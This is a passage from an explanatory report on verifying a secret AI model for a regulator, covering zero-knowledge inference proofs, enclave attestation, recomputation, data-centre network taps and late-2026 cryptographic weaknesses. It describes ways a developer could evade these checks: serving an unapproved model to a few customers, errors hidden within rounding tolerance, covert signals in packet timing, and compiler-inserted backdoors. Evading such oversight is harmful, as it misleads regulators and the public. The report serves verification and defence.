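| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Networks that correct errors in their input | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Control networks from a verification contest | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability networks from the same contest | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The most productive tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which the authors help develop, gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 162 programs, and its 2026 version solved 114. The largest network in the test had 170,000 parameters, and the regulator's model is more than two million times larger.

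Specialised methods do better. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) starts from a quick test of local robustness. In exact arithmetic, a picture's label is safe if m > Lε, where m is the winning label's lead over a rival, L is a limit on how fast that lead can change, and ε is the permitted change to the picture. Murray also bounds the rounding error over all the permitted pictures and requires m to exceed Lε by that margin. The check takes milliseconds per picture, and the extra margin made little difference for all but one of the image models. But the method applies to simple networks and excludes smooth activation functions, which large language models commonly use.

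Murray also tested whether rounding matters in practice. A search on three normally trained image classifiers, at the usual values of ε, found no picture that exposed a false certificate. Murray then altered a classifier of handwritten digits to magnify its rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and a formally verified tool that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Rounding may therefore be a minor worry for an honest developer checking its own model, but a regulator has to take it more seriously because the developer chooses the weights.

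The program that runs can also differ from the network that was verified. Developers often convert a network to another file format before analysing it, and George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean* that the conversion can lose parts of the program or change details such as the padding around an image. The proof then holds for a slightly different network. A compiler translates the program again, and Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) describe in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* how a compromised compiler can add hidden behaviour that a review of the source code would miss. TorchLean reduces these risks by having developers define a network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and use that definition for training, running and proving. But the proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors, where a large model does most of its computation.

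Dickson also observed that an online customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether it describes the system they are using. He concluded that only intensive, continuous inspection would establish this and that leading companies would probably refuse it. Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and secure hardware instead. This part of Dickson's case is now weaker, because prototypes such as FlashProve let a developer prove which model produced a reply.

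### Tools, prompts and updates

A deployed assistant's input includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and whatever its tools return, such as the text of a web page. A proof that assumes a particular system prompt no longer applies once the developer rewords that prompt. A proof that covers every possible prompt and tool result would still apply, but it would be harder to find, and the property is less likely to be true across all of them. New weights change the model itself, so the developer has to prove the property again. Nobody appears to have measured how much work this would take for a large model, which is unsurprising because neither side expects a direct proof about one.

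Supporters try to keep the parts that change outside the proof. In *Containment Verification* the proof concerns the layer of software through which an agent acts, so the developer can replace the model without redoing the proof. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through that layer, and the proof covers a mathematical model of the software rather than the running Python code. The demonstration used an agent framework with only four types of action, and a new tool that needs another type would require new rules and a new proof. A badly written rule may also pass verification without preventing anything, because it never applies to any action.

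Blocking bad actions doesn't guarantee that the agent does its job safely, either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of agents that handle transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely.

Sirman and colleagues' argument about repeated doses holds for any network that meets the condition on a single dose, so after retraining, a developer has to repeat only the automatic check of that condition. This works because the condition is simple and the network is small enough for the tool.

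### What a smaller model would solve

Finding a proof, finding it again after each update, and accounting for rounding all become much harder as models grow. Murray's method makes it manageable to account for rounding in small networks. A smaller model would also make it easier to compare the compiled program with the network in the proof, but somebody would still have to compare them.

The other objections would remain. The dosing network has only about 9,000 parameters, yet the main doubts about its guarantee concern the model of the patient's body. The network's specification was easy to write because its task is narrow and its output is a single number. Even if a chatbot were small enough to verify completely, the regulator would still have no definition of helping with an attack.

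## The case for proving facts about a hidden model

The regulator also wants to know that the public is using the model it approved, which can be established without defining harm. Whether given weights turn a given prompt into a given reply is a matter of arithmetic, with an exact answer for a model of any size. Some cryptographers therefore propose that developers keep their models secret and provide zero-knowledge proofs of what the models computed.

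*How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) contrasts AI audits with financial ones. Everyone sees the same balance sheet that the auditor certified, but an AI company's customers see only the model's outputs, so the company could swap the certified model for another without their noticing. The auditor could keep a copy of the model and rerun queries on request, but the company would then have to reveal the model, and the public would have to trust an auditor whom the company pays.

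Garg and colleagues want developers to produce proofs instead. A proof of training would show that the model was trained on data with the required properties, such as a demographically diverse set of faces for facial recognition. A proof of inference would show that the same model produced a given output. Anyone, not only the regulator, could check either proof.

Work on inference is further along. Scaramuzza and colleagues designed ZKMLOps, a framework for auditors, and illustrated it with a bank whose credit-risk model is secret. An auditing firm wants to confirm that the bank's scores come from the approved model and approved data. The bank sends a proof, a key for checking it, and fingerprints of the model and the data. The auditor can check the proof months later without contacting the bank again. Scaramuzza and colleagues stress that the auditor still has to trust the cryptography and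 the link between the fingerprint and the model, though not the bank's honesty.

### What the proof has to guarantee

The statement to be proved has the form

C(x, w) = y

where C is a computation, x and y are public, and w is secret. For the regulator's example, w is the set of weights, x is the prompt together with the published commitment, and y is the reply. The developer has to show that it knows weights that match the commitment and turn this prompt into this reply.

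A proof system is complete if an honest prover can always convince the checker of a true statement. (For a verification tool, "complete" means instead that the tool always reaches an answer.) Completeness protects a developer that served the approved model, because it can always prove that it did.

Soundness protects the regulator because it means a prover cannot convince the checker of a false statement, except with a tiny probability that cryptographers accept in practice. Most systems are also sound only against provers with limited computing power, who would have to solve an infeasibly hard mathematical problem to cheat.

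Zero knowledge protects the developer's secret. Formally, it means that somebody without the secret could fabricate a record of the exchange that looks just like a real one, so the record cannot contain information about the secret. This is compatible with soundness because the fabricator may pick the checker's random questions in advance, which a real prover cannot do.

### Converting the model and committing to it

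Proof systems calculate with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. The developer therefore first converts the model to whole numbers by multiplying each weight by a power of two and rounding. With a factor of 2^8, for example, a weight of 0.73 becomes 187, which stands for about 0.7305. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result with a factor of 2^16, so the developer must scale it down and round again, and the proof has to cover that rounding too. The prime must be larger than any sum that a correct computation can produce.

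Developers can prove a model's inference in zero knowledge even when the model is very large. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes an integer version of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, that allows such proofs.

Integer arithmetic avoids the ambiguity of floating-point rounding because it gives the same result on every machine. But the proof is then about the integer version of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error from the conversion at up to one part in a thousand, and ask the bank's engineers to confirm that this is below the threshold that matters to the regulator. A small error is tolerable in a credit score, but in a chatbot a slight change in probabilities can change one token and then everything after it, so the developer would do better to serve the integer version.

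The developer next commits to the integers by publishing a hash, a short string that a hash function computes from data of any length. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. ZKMLOps hashes the weights together with the compiled description of the computation and its lookup tables. Any later change to these produces a different hash, so an updated model needs a new commitment. The developer should also include a secret random number in the hashed data. Otherwise, anyone who suspected that the hidden model was a copy of Maverick could check by hashing Maverick and comparing the two hashes.

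### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a layer receives the matrix X and multiplies it by the weights W to get Y. With semicolons between rows, let

X = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], Y = XW = [19 22; 43 50]

A checker who knows all three matrices can confirm the product without redoing it. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test in which the checker picks a random vector r and compares Yr with X(Wr). With r = (10, 3):

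- Yr = (19·10 + 22·3, 43·10 + 50·3) = (256, 580)
- Wr = (5·10 + 6·3, 7·10 + 8·3) = (68, 94)
- X(Wr) = (1·68 + 2·94, 3·68 + 4·94) = (256, 580)

The results agree. If the developer had claimed 51 instead of 50, Yr would have been (256, 583), and the test would have failed.

A cheat who knew r in advance could get a false product past the check. Changing the bottom row of Y to 46 and 40 introduces errors of +3 and −10, which cancel when r = (10, 3), since 46·10 + 40·3 = 580, the correct value. They don't cancel when r = (10, 4), where the false row gives 620 and the true row gives 630. The checker must therefore choose r after the developer has fixed its answer.

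If a row of Y is wrong by d1 and d2, the error goes undetected only when d1·r1 + d2·r2 is divisible by p. When d2 is not zero, exactly one of the p possible values of r2 makes this happen for any given r1, so the chance of missing the error is 1 in p. That is about 1 per cent if p is 101, and less than one in two billion billion if p is about 2^61.

For two n-by-n matrices, the test takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product takes n³. With matrices as small as these, the test takes more multiplications than the product, 12 instead of 8, but when n is 10,000 it takes 300 million instead of a trillion.

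### Why the weights need more protection

The regulator can't use Freivalds' test as it stands, because computing Wr requires W. The developer could compute Wr and send only the result, but the regulator would have no reason to believe it, and the results would soon reveal the weights. For r = (10, 3) the developer would send (68, 94), and for r = (10, 4) it would send (74, 102). The difference, (6, 8), is the second column of W. The regulator could then calculate the first column, so two tests would reveal the whole matrix.

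Showing the regulator X and Y would be just as bad, since anyone can usually work out W from enough inputs and outputs of a layer. The developer also has to keep the intermediate results secret, prove each step against the commitment, and disguise every number it sends.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value at a random point. Applied to a matrix product, it leaves the checker needing just one number computed from W. Here is the protocol for the same matrices:

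1. The checker picks random numbers a = 5 and b = 4. It blends the rows of Y in the proportions 1 − a and a, which are −4 and 5, and the resulting columns in the proportions 1 − b and b, which are −3 and 4. The result is 231. Blending the rows of X the same way gives (11, 12), and blending the columns of W gives (9, 11). If Y is correct, 231 must equal 11·9 + 12·11, and it does.
2. The developer, who knows these blended values, sends the polynomial g(t) = (11 + t)(9 + 2t) = 2t² + 31t + 99. It equals the first term of the sum, 99, at t = 0 and the second term, 132, at t = 1. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 231.
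3. The checker picks a random t, say 7, and computes g(7) = 414.
4. The developer states the two factors at t = 7, which are 11 + 7 = 18 and 9 + 14 = 23. The checker confirms that 18 × 23 = 414.

Only the 23 depends on the weights. It is a blend of the four entries of W in proportions that a, b and t determine. With a suitable commitment, the developer can prove that 23 is the right blend of the committed weights without revealing them. The 18 is a blend of the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The developer can therefore prove that the 18 is correct in the same way, working back layer by layer to the prompt, which the checker knows.

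Suppose the developer again claims 51 instead of 50. The blend of Y becomes 251, and the developer must send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 251. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points. With p = 101, a random t therefore leads to a contradiction with probability at least 99/101, unless the developer can also lie about the committed weights.

The sum here has only two terms. In a larger matrix product, each round of the protocol halves the number of terms, so a sum of 16,384 terms takes 14 rounds. A false claim about such a sum has a probability of at most 28/p of passing all 14 rounds.

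Cryptographers call the layer-by-layer version GKR, after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* explains that it suits neural networks because they have many layers that each process a lot of data in parallel. Many older systems require a commitment to every intermediate result, which takes a lot of computation. GKR requires commitments only to the input and output, and uses sumcheck to verify the steps between them. The weights count as an input, so the developer must commit to them too, but it can reuse that commitment for every reply.

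Wang uses a related method that turns each matrix into a polynomial in a random number z. For the matrices above, the checker would test whether

19 + 22z + 43z² + 50z³ = (1 + 3z²)(5 + 6z) + (2 + 4z²)(7 + 8z)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left. If any entry of Y were wrong, the two sides would agree for at most three values of z. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 10,000-by-10,000 weight matrix, the number of conditions to prove falls from about 100 billion to about 110 million. Wang then splits the work into small pieces, proves each one and merges the proofs in pairs until one proof of constant size remains.

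Wang adds that a developer can reuse the part of the proof about W for later prompts. Reuse needs care because that part depends on z, and a developer that knew z before fixing Y could choose errors that cancel, like the 46 and 40 in the example.

### Functions that need a table

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that additions and multiplications cannot express exactly. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The rounding after each multiplication cannot be expressed exactly this way either. Developers usually handle such functions with a public table that lists every permitted input and its output. For a function of 16-bit numbers, the table needs 65,536 rows. The developer then has to prove that every input-output pair it used appears in the table, without revealing which rows those were.

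One way to do this encodes each pair as a single number and compares two sums at a random point α:

Σ 1/(α − v) = Σ m/(α − t)

On the left, v runs over the pairs that the network used. On the right, t runs over the rows of the table, and m is the number of times the network used each row. Suppose a layer applied ReLU to −1 once and to 2 twice. The left side has one term for the pair (−1, 0) and two identical terms for (2, 2). The right side has the same terms, with the two identical ones combined into one fraction with m = 2. If the developer had used the false pair (−1, 1), the left side would contain a term that no row of the table could match, and the two sums would differ for almost every α. The developer can use sumcheck to prove that the sums were computed correctly.

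Some functions don't need a table, because checking an answer is easier than computing it. Language models, for example, repeatedly divide by a square root to keep their numbers in a manageable range. Wang's system proves that step with inequalities. To show that 7 is the square root of 50, rounded down, the developer only has to prove that 7² ≤ 50 < 8².

The choice of each token needs a proof as well. If the software picks tokens partly at random, a developer could rerun the model until it produced a reply the developer liked. The developer should therefore have to fix the source of the randomness before seeing the prompt. Garg and colleagues list among the common demands of AI regulation that decisions be reproducible, including any randomness in them.

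### Hashes in place of questions

So far the checker has had to be present to supply random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic, a technique from 1986, removes that requirement. The developer hashes everything it has already committed to and sent, and uses the result as the next random number. The developer cannot plan errors that cancel, because changing Y also changes the hash and therefore r. The whole proof becomes a file that anyone can check at any time, including the bank's auditor months later.

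Hashing lets a dishonest developer try false answers in private until one happens to produce a hash that makes it pass, whereas in a live exchange the developer gets a single attempt and is exposed if it fails. If p were 101, this would take about a hundred attempts. Real systems therefore draw their challenges from a range so large that nobody could make enough attempts.

### Masking what would leak

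The developer still reveals too much, since g(t) and the factors 18 and 23 all depend on secret numbers. It hides these values by adding random numbers. Before it learns the challenges, it commits to a random polynomial m(t) and states the sum m(0) + m(1). It then receives a random multiplier ρ and runs the sumcheck on g + ρm instead of g. If the claim about g is false, the claimed total for g + ρm is correct for at most one value of ρ, so masking barely weakens the test.

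With p = 101, the value g(7) = 414 leaves a remainder of 10. Adding a mask of 95 gives 105, and the checker sees only its remainder, 4. Every mask was equally likely, so the 4 could have come from any value of g(7). The developer also has to hide the two factors, so it proves inside commitments that they multiply correctly.

Masking protects only what the proof would reveal, so the reply itself still carries information about the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues also exclude leaks through physical signals from the prover's computer, which masking the proof would not prevent.

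### Cheap to check, expensive to produce

The checker never runs the model. It sends or computes a few random numbers per layer, checks some short polynomials and verifies a few values against the commitment. Scaramuzza and colleagues call a proof succinct if its size and the time to check it grow no faster than a polynomial in

λ + |x| + log |C|

where λ sets the level of security, |x| measures the public input and |C| measures the computation being proved. The logarithm matters most, because doubling the computation adds only 1 to it. In a system with this property, a regulator with an ordinary computer could check a model that fills a data centre.

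The developer saves no work in this way. It has to run the whole model and keep the intermediate results, then go over them again to compute the polynomials for sumcheck. It also has to account for every rounding and table lookup. The arithmetic is slower too, because graphics processors are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers quickly, while the numbers in a proof may be more than 250 bits long. Each commitment that uses elliptic curves requires many operations on curve points, and each operation requires many multiplications of long numbers. In the ZKMLOps tests, a network with 7,800 parameters took about 7 microseconds to run and 0.7 seconds to prove, although fixed overhead makes up a large share of the proving time for such a small model.

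Designers can reduce the work of proving by adding to the work of checking, or the reverse. For training, Garg and colleagues accept longer proofs and slower checking, because a regulator has to check each model's training only once, while proving it adds to a process that is already very expensive. Fast proving is also the priority for a developer that has to produce a proof for every reply.

### What the proofs rest on

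Freivalds' test and sumcheck don't depend on any unproved assumption. Their chance of error follows from counting the points where two different polynomials can agree. The commitments and hashes do rely on unproved assumptions.

Many commitments use elliptic curves, which are sets of points that a computer can add together. Multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the two points is believed to be infeasible on a well-chosen curve. Recovering the number is called the discrete logarithm problem. Some systems also use pairings, an extra operation on certain curves that lets a checker test products of hidden numbers and allows very short proofs.

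The pairing-based systems in the ZKMLOps tests require a setup in which participants generate a secret number, publish curve points that depend on it and then destroy the number. Anyone who kept the number could forge proofs, so Scaramuzza and colleagues trust the setup only if the public could observe it. Someone could also recover the number by solving the discrete logarithm problem for one of the published points. A single very large computation could let them forge any number of proofs, for every developer who relied on the same setup.

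Commitments can also rest on hash functions alone. A forger would then have to find two different inputs with the same hash. STARKs, a family of proof systems built this way, need no secret setup, but their proofs are longer and slower to check. The Fiat–Shamir step relies on a stronger assumption, that the hash function's outputs behave like random numbers. Nobody can prove this of a real hash function, and cryptographers have constructed artificial protocols for which the step fails.

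A proof's secrecy often depends on weaker assumptions than its soundness. A perfectly random mask hides a number even from someone with unlimited computing power, and Groth16, one of the two pairing-based systems in the ZKMLOps tests, is zero-knowledge in this strong sense. Someone who breaks the elliptic curve it relies on in ten years could forge new proofs but couldn't extract weights from old ones. Encrypted messages are more exposed, since an adversary can store them now and read them once it can break the encryption.

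### The warnings of late 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency cited discoveries by leading AI companies. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces a statement in which eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice.

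Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected systems, but said the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, were not among them. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, understands that the advance works on ordinary computers and affects at least one widely used system.

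The NSA told operators to record where they use algorithms outside its approved lists. These include pairing-based cryptography and every elliptic curve except two larger ones. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that curves of about 256 bits are broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The inference is plausible, but the advisory does not state it, and an algorithm's absence from an approved list is weak evidence of a new attack.

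The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, issued a more specific warning on 6 December. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026) reports that the foundation no longer considers the BN254 curve secure against existing computers. The foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, a service that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide the origin of payments, to withdraw their money. Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, saw a real chance that one forged proof could empty the service, which held several hundred million dollars.

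Both proving programs in the ZKMLOps tests use BN254. Scaramuzza and colleagues knew that a large quantum computer would break it. They accepted that risk for the bank because the bank's proofs would matter for only five to ten years, and they expected such a computer to take longer than that to build. An attack that runs on ordinary computers undermines that reasoning.

Nobody has published the attack, so the amount of computation it needs is uncertain. Cryptographers measure security in bits, and each lost bit halves an attacker's work. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says cryptography behind Ethereum's validators is 'no longer comfortably safe'* (2026) reports that Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, puts BN254 at about 78 bits before the new discoveries and perhaps 60 now, against a usual target of 128. He says he relies partly on rumour.

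| Basis of the commitment | Proof systems that use it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BN254 curve, with pairings | Both programs that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested | The Ethereum Foundation considers it insecure |
| BLS12-381 curve, with pairings | Some other pairing-based systems | Buterin thinks a nation state may be able to break it |
| Curves of about 256 bits, without pairings | Wang's version of DeepSeek | Valsorda infers a weakness in widely used curves of this size; the warnings do not name Wang's |
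| Hash functions | STARKs | No new weakness announced |
| Structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) | Some newer systems | Anthropic found a theoretical quantum attack that is impractical at real key sizes |

Valsorda explains that the NSA, in its advice, uses "post-quantum cryptography" to mean two NIST standards, one for exchanging keys and one for digital signatures. Neither can prove anything about a neural network, so they can't replace the proof systems. The standards rely on structured lattices. Anthropic says it now has less long-term confidence in such lattices, but it still counts the two standards among the strongest available.

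Hash-based proofs are the obvious alternative, and Buterin wants Ethereum to move toward them. ZKMLOps could switch to a STARK without changing the software that coordinates an audit, but the developer would have to prepare the model again and produce new proofs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of more than 20 cryptographers, recommends building systems that let people quickly replace any one method. Its advice, which thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, concerns encryption and signatures but applies equally well to proofs that regulators keep for years.

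Regulators would also need to record when they receive each proof. A proof that demonstrably existed before anyone could attack the curve it relies on remains good evidence, but an identical file that turns up later may be a forgery. The developer would be the one with a motive to forge it. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods, which is reasonable while others upgrade. But this means that two of the companies regulators most want to check may know more than the regulators' own cryptographers about which proofs can be forged.

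## The case for checking by trusted hardware and inspection

A zero-knowledge proof lets a regulator check a hidden model without trusting any of the developer's machines. Supporters of hardware checks think regulators could verify the largest models sooner by making a few machines trustworthy and monitoring the rest. Bicakci (April 2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, chose enclaves because proofs were too slow for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve's later test on a 400-billion-parameter model weakened that argument.

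An enclave can also run a regulator's secret test on a developer's secret model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the regulator. A regulator that wants a proof has to disclose what it is looking for, and would still have to if proofs were faster.

### How attestation works

Whoever runs an ordinary server can read everything on it. The operating system has access to all the memory, and so does the hypervisor, the program that divides a cloud server among customers. An enclave removes that access and lets an outsider confirm which program is inside. Bicakci's account of the process comes down to four steps:

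1. The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts it, so the operating system and the hypervisor see only scrambled data.
2. As software loads into this area, the processor hashes the code and its settings. Engineers call the resulting hash the measurement. Changing a single character of the code changes it.
3. The checker sends a fresh random number. The processor signs this number and the measurement with a secret key held in the chip. The number prevents the developer from passing off an old statement as new.
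4. The checker follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the chip's maker, which vouches for the key. It then compares the measurement with that of the software it expected.

The checker has to know which measurement to expect. If the developer publishes the program and the instructions for building it, anyone can build a copy and compute the measurement. The weights can stay secret, because the program can hash them inside the enclave and include only the hash in a signed statement.

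Attestation also lets a developer send secrets into the enclave safely. The program in the enclave creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key, and has the processor sign the public key along with the measurement. After checking this signed statement, the developer can encrypt its weights so that only this program can decrypt them.

Bicakci applies the method to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. Attestation can show a rejected applicant that the agency used the declared model and rules, and that nobody altered the score afterwards. It can't show that the score was fair. It also can't show that the software works correctly, because a faulty program produces a valid measurement too.

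### A secret test for a secret model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that brings a developer's model and an auditor's test together in an enclave. Their protocol has three stages:

- **Preparation.** If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it by rounding the weights more coarsely, then signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
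- **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a new enclave and send it their encrypted model and encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the model, the test and the score.
- **Use.** The model answers the public from an enclave, which first confirms that the model's hash matches the published one. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

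The regulator could write 500 requests for help with a cyberattack and submit them as its test, without ever seeing the model's weights. The developer would never see the requests, so it couldn't train the model to refuse only those 500.

The developer must accept a test program that it can't read, and a hostile program might try to copy the weights out. Schnabl and colleagues therefore run the test in a sandbox, a closed area within the enclave, and release only one overall score, which is far too small to contain 800 gigabytes of weights. So the regulator learns how many requests the model refused but can't read the replies that failed. As with any test, the result covers only the requests that were tried.

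The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. They compared the results with those from the same model outside an enclave.

| | Ordinary processor, enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
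|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Quality score for summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave barely slowed the model, but it needed a larger rented server, which made it 2.2 times as expensive as an ordinary processor without an enclave. Using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor added far more to the cost. Schnabl and colleagues report a 21.7-fold overhead relative to a graphics processor, but that figure compares the two setups without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

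This overhead is tolerable for an audit because audits are short. A million-token test would cost $58 and take a single enclave six days. A speed of 1.84 tokens per second is far too slow for serving the public. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors that have their own enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100.

Compression may matter more to a regulator than cost does. The compressed model answered fewer knowledge questions correctly, and it might also refuse different requests. If the public uses the full model, the regulator has not tested the model in use. The signed link between the two versions shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

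The cryptographic warnings of December 2026 apply to enclaves too. The prototype protects the weights in transit with an elliptic curve of about 256 bits, the size that Valsorda suspects is weak. Anyone who recorded the encrypted weights and later broke the curve could decrypt them. Schnabl and colleagues say a working system could use post-quantum methods instead.

### Checking a large model in pieces

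The regulator's model is 50 times larger than the one in the prototype. Its weights would fill at least ten H100 processors, but Schnabl and colleagues found in 2025 that the enclaves on H100s could not span multiple processors. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, describes current enclaves as generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

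Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoid the limit by never loading the whole model into an enclave. The developer runs the model on ordinary graphics processors at full speed, saves the numbers that pass between groups of a few layers, and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks a group. The enclave loads only that group and its saved input, recomputes the output and compares it with the saved output. Because each group's output is the next group's input, the reply is correct if every group is computed correctly.

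The same method can check fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a customer's data. Other researchers hope to prove whole training runs cryptographically. Jin and colleagues' enclave needs room for only one group of layers, so the method could in principle handle a model of any size. But it detects cheating after the event, and the developer has to store the intermediate results until the check is done. The enclave also accepts small rounding differences, so a dishonest developer could try to keep its changes within that tolerance.

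### Running a sample again

Jin and colleagues' check is a form of recomputation, which means checking a declared computation by running a sample of it again on trusted machines. These machines can be few and slow because the sample is small. If a fraction p of the developer's records are false and the checker tests k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

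In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 tests have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer that falsifies one record in 1,000. The chance is the same whether the developer has a million records or a trillion.

Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If the developer substitutes another model for one reply in a million, 3,200 tests have a 0.3 per cent chance of detecting it. Recomputation would therefore expose a developer that replaced the approved model for everyone, but probably not one that gave a few chosen customers a different model.

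An honest rerun may not reproduce the original reply exactly, because rounding can differ between runs. Many large models also send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts, and tiny rounding differences can change which parts are chosen. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that deals with these problems.

The machines that rerun the computation need the weights, the code and the users' prompts. The developer won't send these to the regulator's machines, and the regulator has no reason to trust results from the developer's. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete design, proposes putting the machines in a sealed environment inside the monitored facility. Only a result in an agreed format would leave the sealed environment. Several machines from different supply chains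 would repeat the same computation, so a compromised machine's result would differ from the others'.

### Taps on the cables

Recomputation covers only the work that a developer declares. A developer could declare every reply it sends to the public and leave out a secret training run in the same building. Cankaya and colleagues want to expose such work by recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre:

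1. A device on the data centre's connections to the outside copies the traffic and hashes it.
2. The checker receives the hashes, and the developer stores the traffic.
3. The checker later picks hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data in a secure facility.
4. Trusted machines there rerun the declared computation and test whether it explains the data.

A developer might hide a message in ordinary traffic by varying the delay between packets, the small units in which networks send data, or by using header fields that the sender can fill in freely. The device therefore evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers. The two sides generate these numbers jointly, so neither can choose them.

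The developer, for its part, has reason to worry that a device that sends information to the checker could send more than it should. Cankaya and colleagues add an optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, to the line that carries the hashes. The developer gets a copy of everything sent to the checker and can confirm that it contains only the correct hashes, and neither side has to trust a chip that the other made.

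The checker learns nothing about the content of the traffic, although the number and timing of the hashes may show how busy the data centre is. The taps can prevent the results of secret work from leaving by cable, but they can't prevent the work itself. A 400-billion-parameter model fits on one disk, so guards at the door matter as much as the taps, and Cankaya and colleagues assume somebody watches the building. They have published a design and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

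Sensors that measure power use are less intrusive. They show only roughly whether chips are training a model or answering users, so they are less likely to expose trade secrets.

| Method | What the checker receives | Where the secrets are exposed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Signed hashes and test scores | Inside the enclave | Depends on the chip's maker; too small for the largest models |
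| Recomputation | Match or mismatch for each sample | On trusted machines in a sealed environment | Likely to miss rare cheating |
| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | In the tap, and later in the sealed environment | Cover only the buildings that have them |
| Power sensors | A rough record of activity | Nowhere directly | Too imprecise to identify a model |

### Pilots in late 2026

Enclaves are already a commercial product. Bicakci notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud serves language models from them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers the technology usable today, on a limited scale, for low-sensitivity computations, but says data centres need serious investment in security before it is used for the most sensitive ones.

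Checks on whole data centres are much less mature. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is building a recomputation system with network taps for one rack of Nvidia H200 processors. Lucid Computing, an American startup, is equipping two servers with 16 H100 processors between them at a government-funded research institute.

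Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the startup will try to verify where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. Lucid aims, for example, to estimate the amount of computation to within 10 per cent from power use. The institute will attack the system using a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. This gives outsiders a much better reason to trust the results than a company's own tests would.

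Lucid also says that nobody knows how to scale from two servers to 100,000 processors. It cites a progress review by Amodo that rates three areas as not on track: the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps, and the physical security of sites. Nobody had begun adversarial tests of recomputation.

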